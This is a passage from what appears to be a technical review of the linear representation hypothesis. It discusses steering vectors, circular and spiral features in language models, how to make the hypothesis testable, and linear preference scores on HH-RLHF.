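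One of Braun's own experiments suggests that agreement is at most part of the cause. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the difference vectors agree more, but it did not clearly improve steering. Vectors from seven kinds of prompt had cosines with each other as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. (Braun tested all of them with one prompt format, which may have favoured the vectors trained on that format.)

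Both studies used questions with two fixed answers, so it's unclear how well the predictors would work for preference pairs with long responses. The signal-to-noise ratio takes little compute to calculate, though, and a low value would be a good reason to test a steering vector carefully before relying on it.

### Features that do not lie along a line

Researchers have found several features that no single direction can represent. Lee and colleagues list days of the week and months of the year, which some language models arrange in a circle, and numbers in addition problems, which lie along a spiral. One kind of recurrent network represents a token's position in a sequence with concentric layers, like those of an onion.

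A linear score can express a preference among items even when the step from one item to the next has no constant direction. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle. Moving from Monday to Tuesday shifts the embedding in one direction, and each later step turns that direction by another 51 degrees. "One day later" therefore has no constant shift, and its mean difference vector is zero because the seven steps add up to zero. But if w points from the centre of the circle towards Wednesday, the score is highest for Wednesday and falls steadily in both directions around the circle. This is the ideal-point model in the special case where all embeddings have the same length.

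Yao and colleagues reply that a circular feature is still linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a plane and an invertible change of coordinates turns planes into planes. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help a method that uses a single direction. Another common reply is that the hypothesis applies only to some features. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample could refute this version, because its defenders can always say that the feature in question isn't one of them. The circles and spirals do refute the stronger version, in which every feature is linear.

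### Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be tested only after researchers specify the model, the location within it, the feature and the data. They give examples in which changing one of these reverses the conclusion. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In some models, relations such as country to capital are linear but company to chief executive is not, apparently because countries appear with their capitals in the training text more often than companies appear with their chief executives.

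Park and colleagues' proofs apply only to the last layer, but most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Li and colleagues' reward heads also did best below the last layer. A proof about the last layer does not justify fitting or steering at a middle layer, although researchers often treat the linear representation hypothesis as general support for both. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

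Under their own definition, a feature has a linear representation if a linear rule predicts it, on the chosen data, with an average error below a stated limit. The model uses that representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output. The first condition corresponds to a linear readout and the second to steering. Neither requires a constant shift, so a method that adds the embedding of feedback would need a further test.

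A testable claim about preferences might be that a linear score on the last hidden state of a frozen Gemma-2B ranks at least 65% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs correctly. The threshold has to allow for disagreement between annotators. If the score ranked only 60% of pairs correctly, the claim would be false for that model, layer and dataset. A similar claim might still hold for a different layer, or for a more specific preference, such as one for shorter answers.
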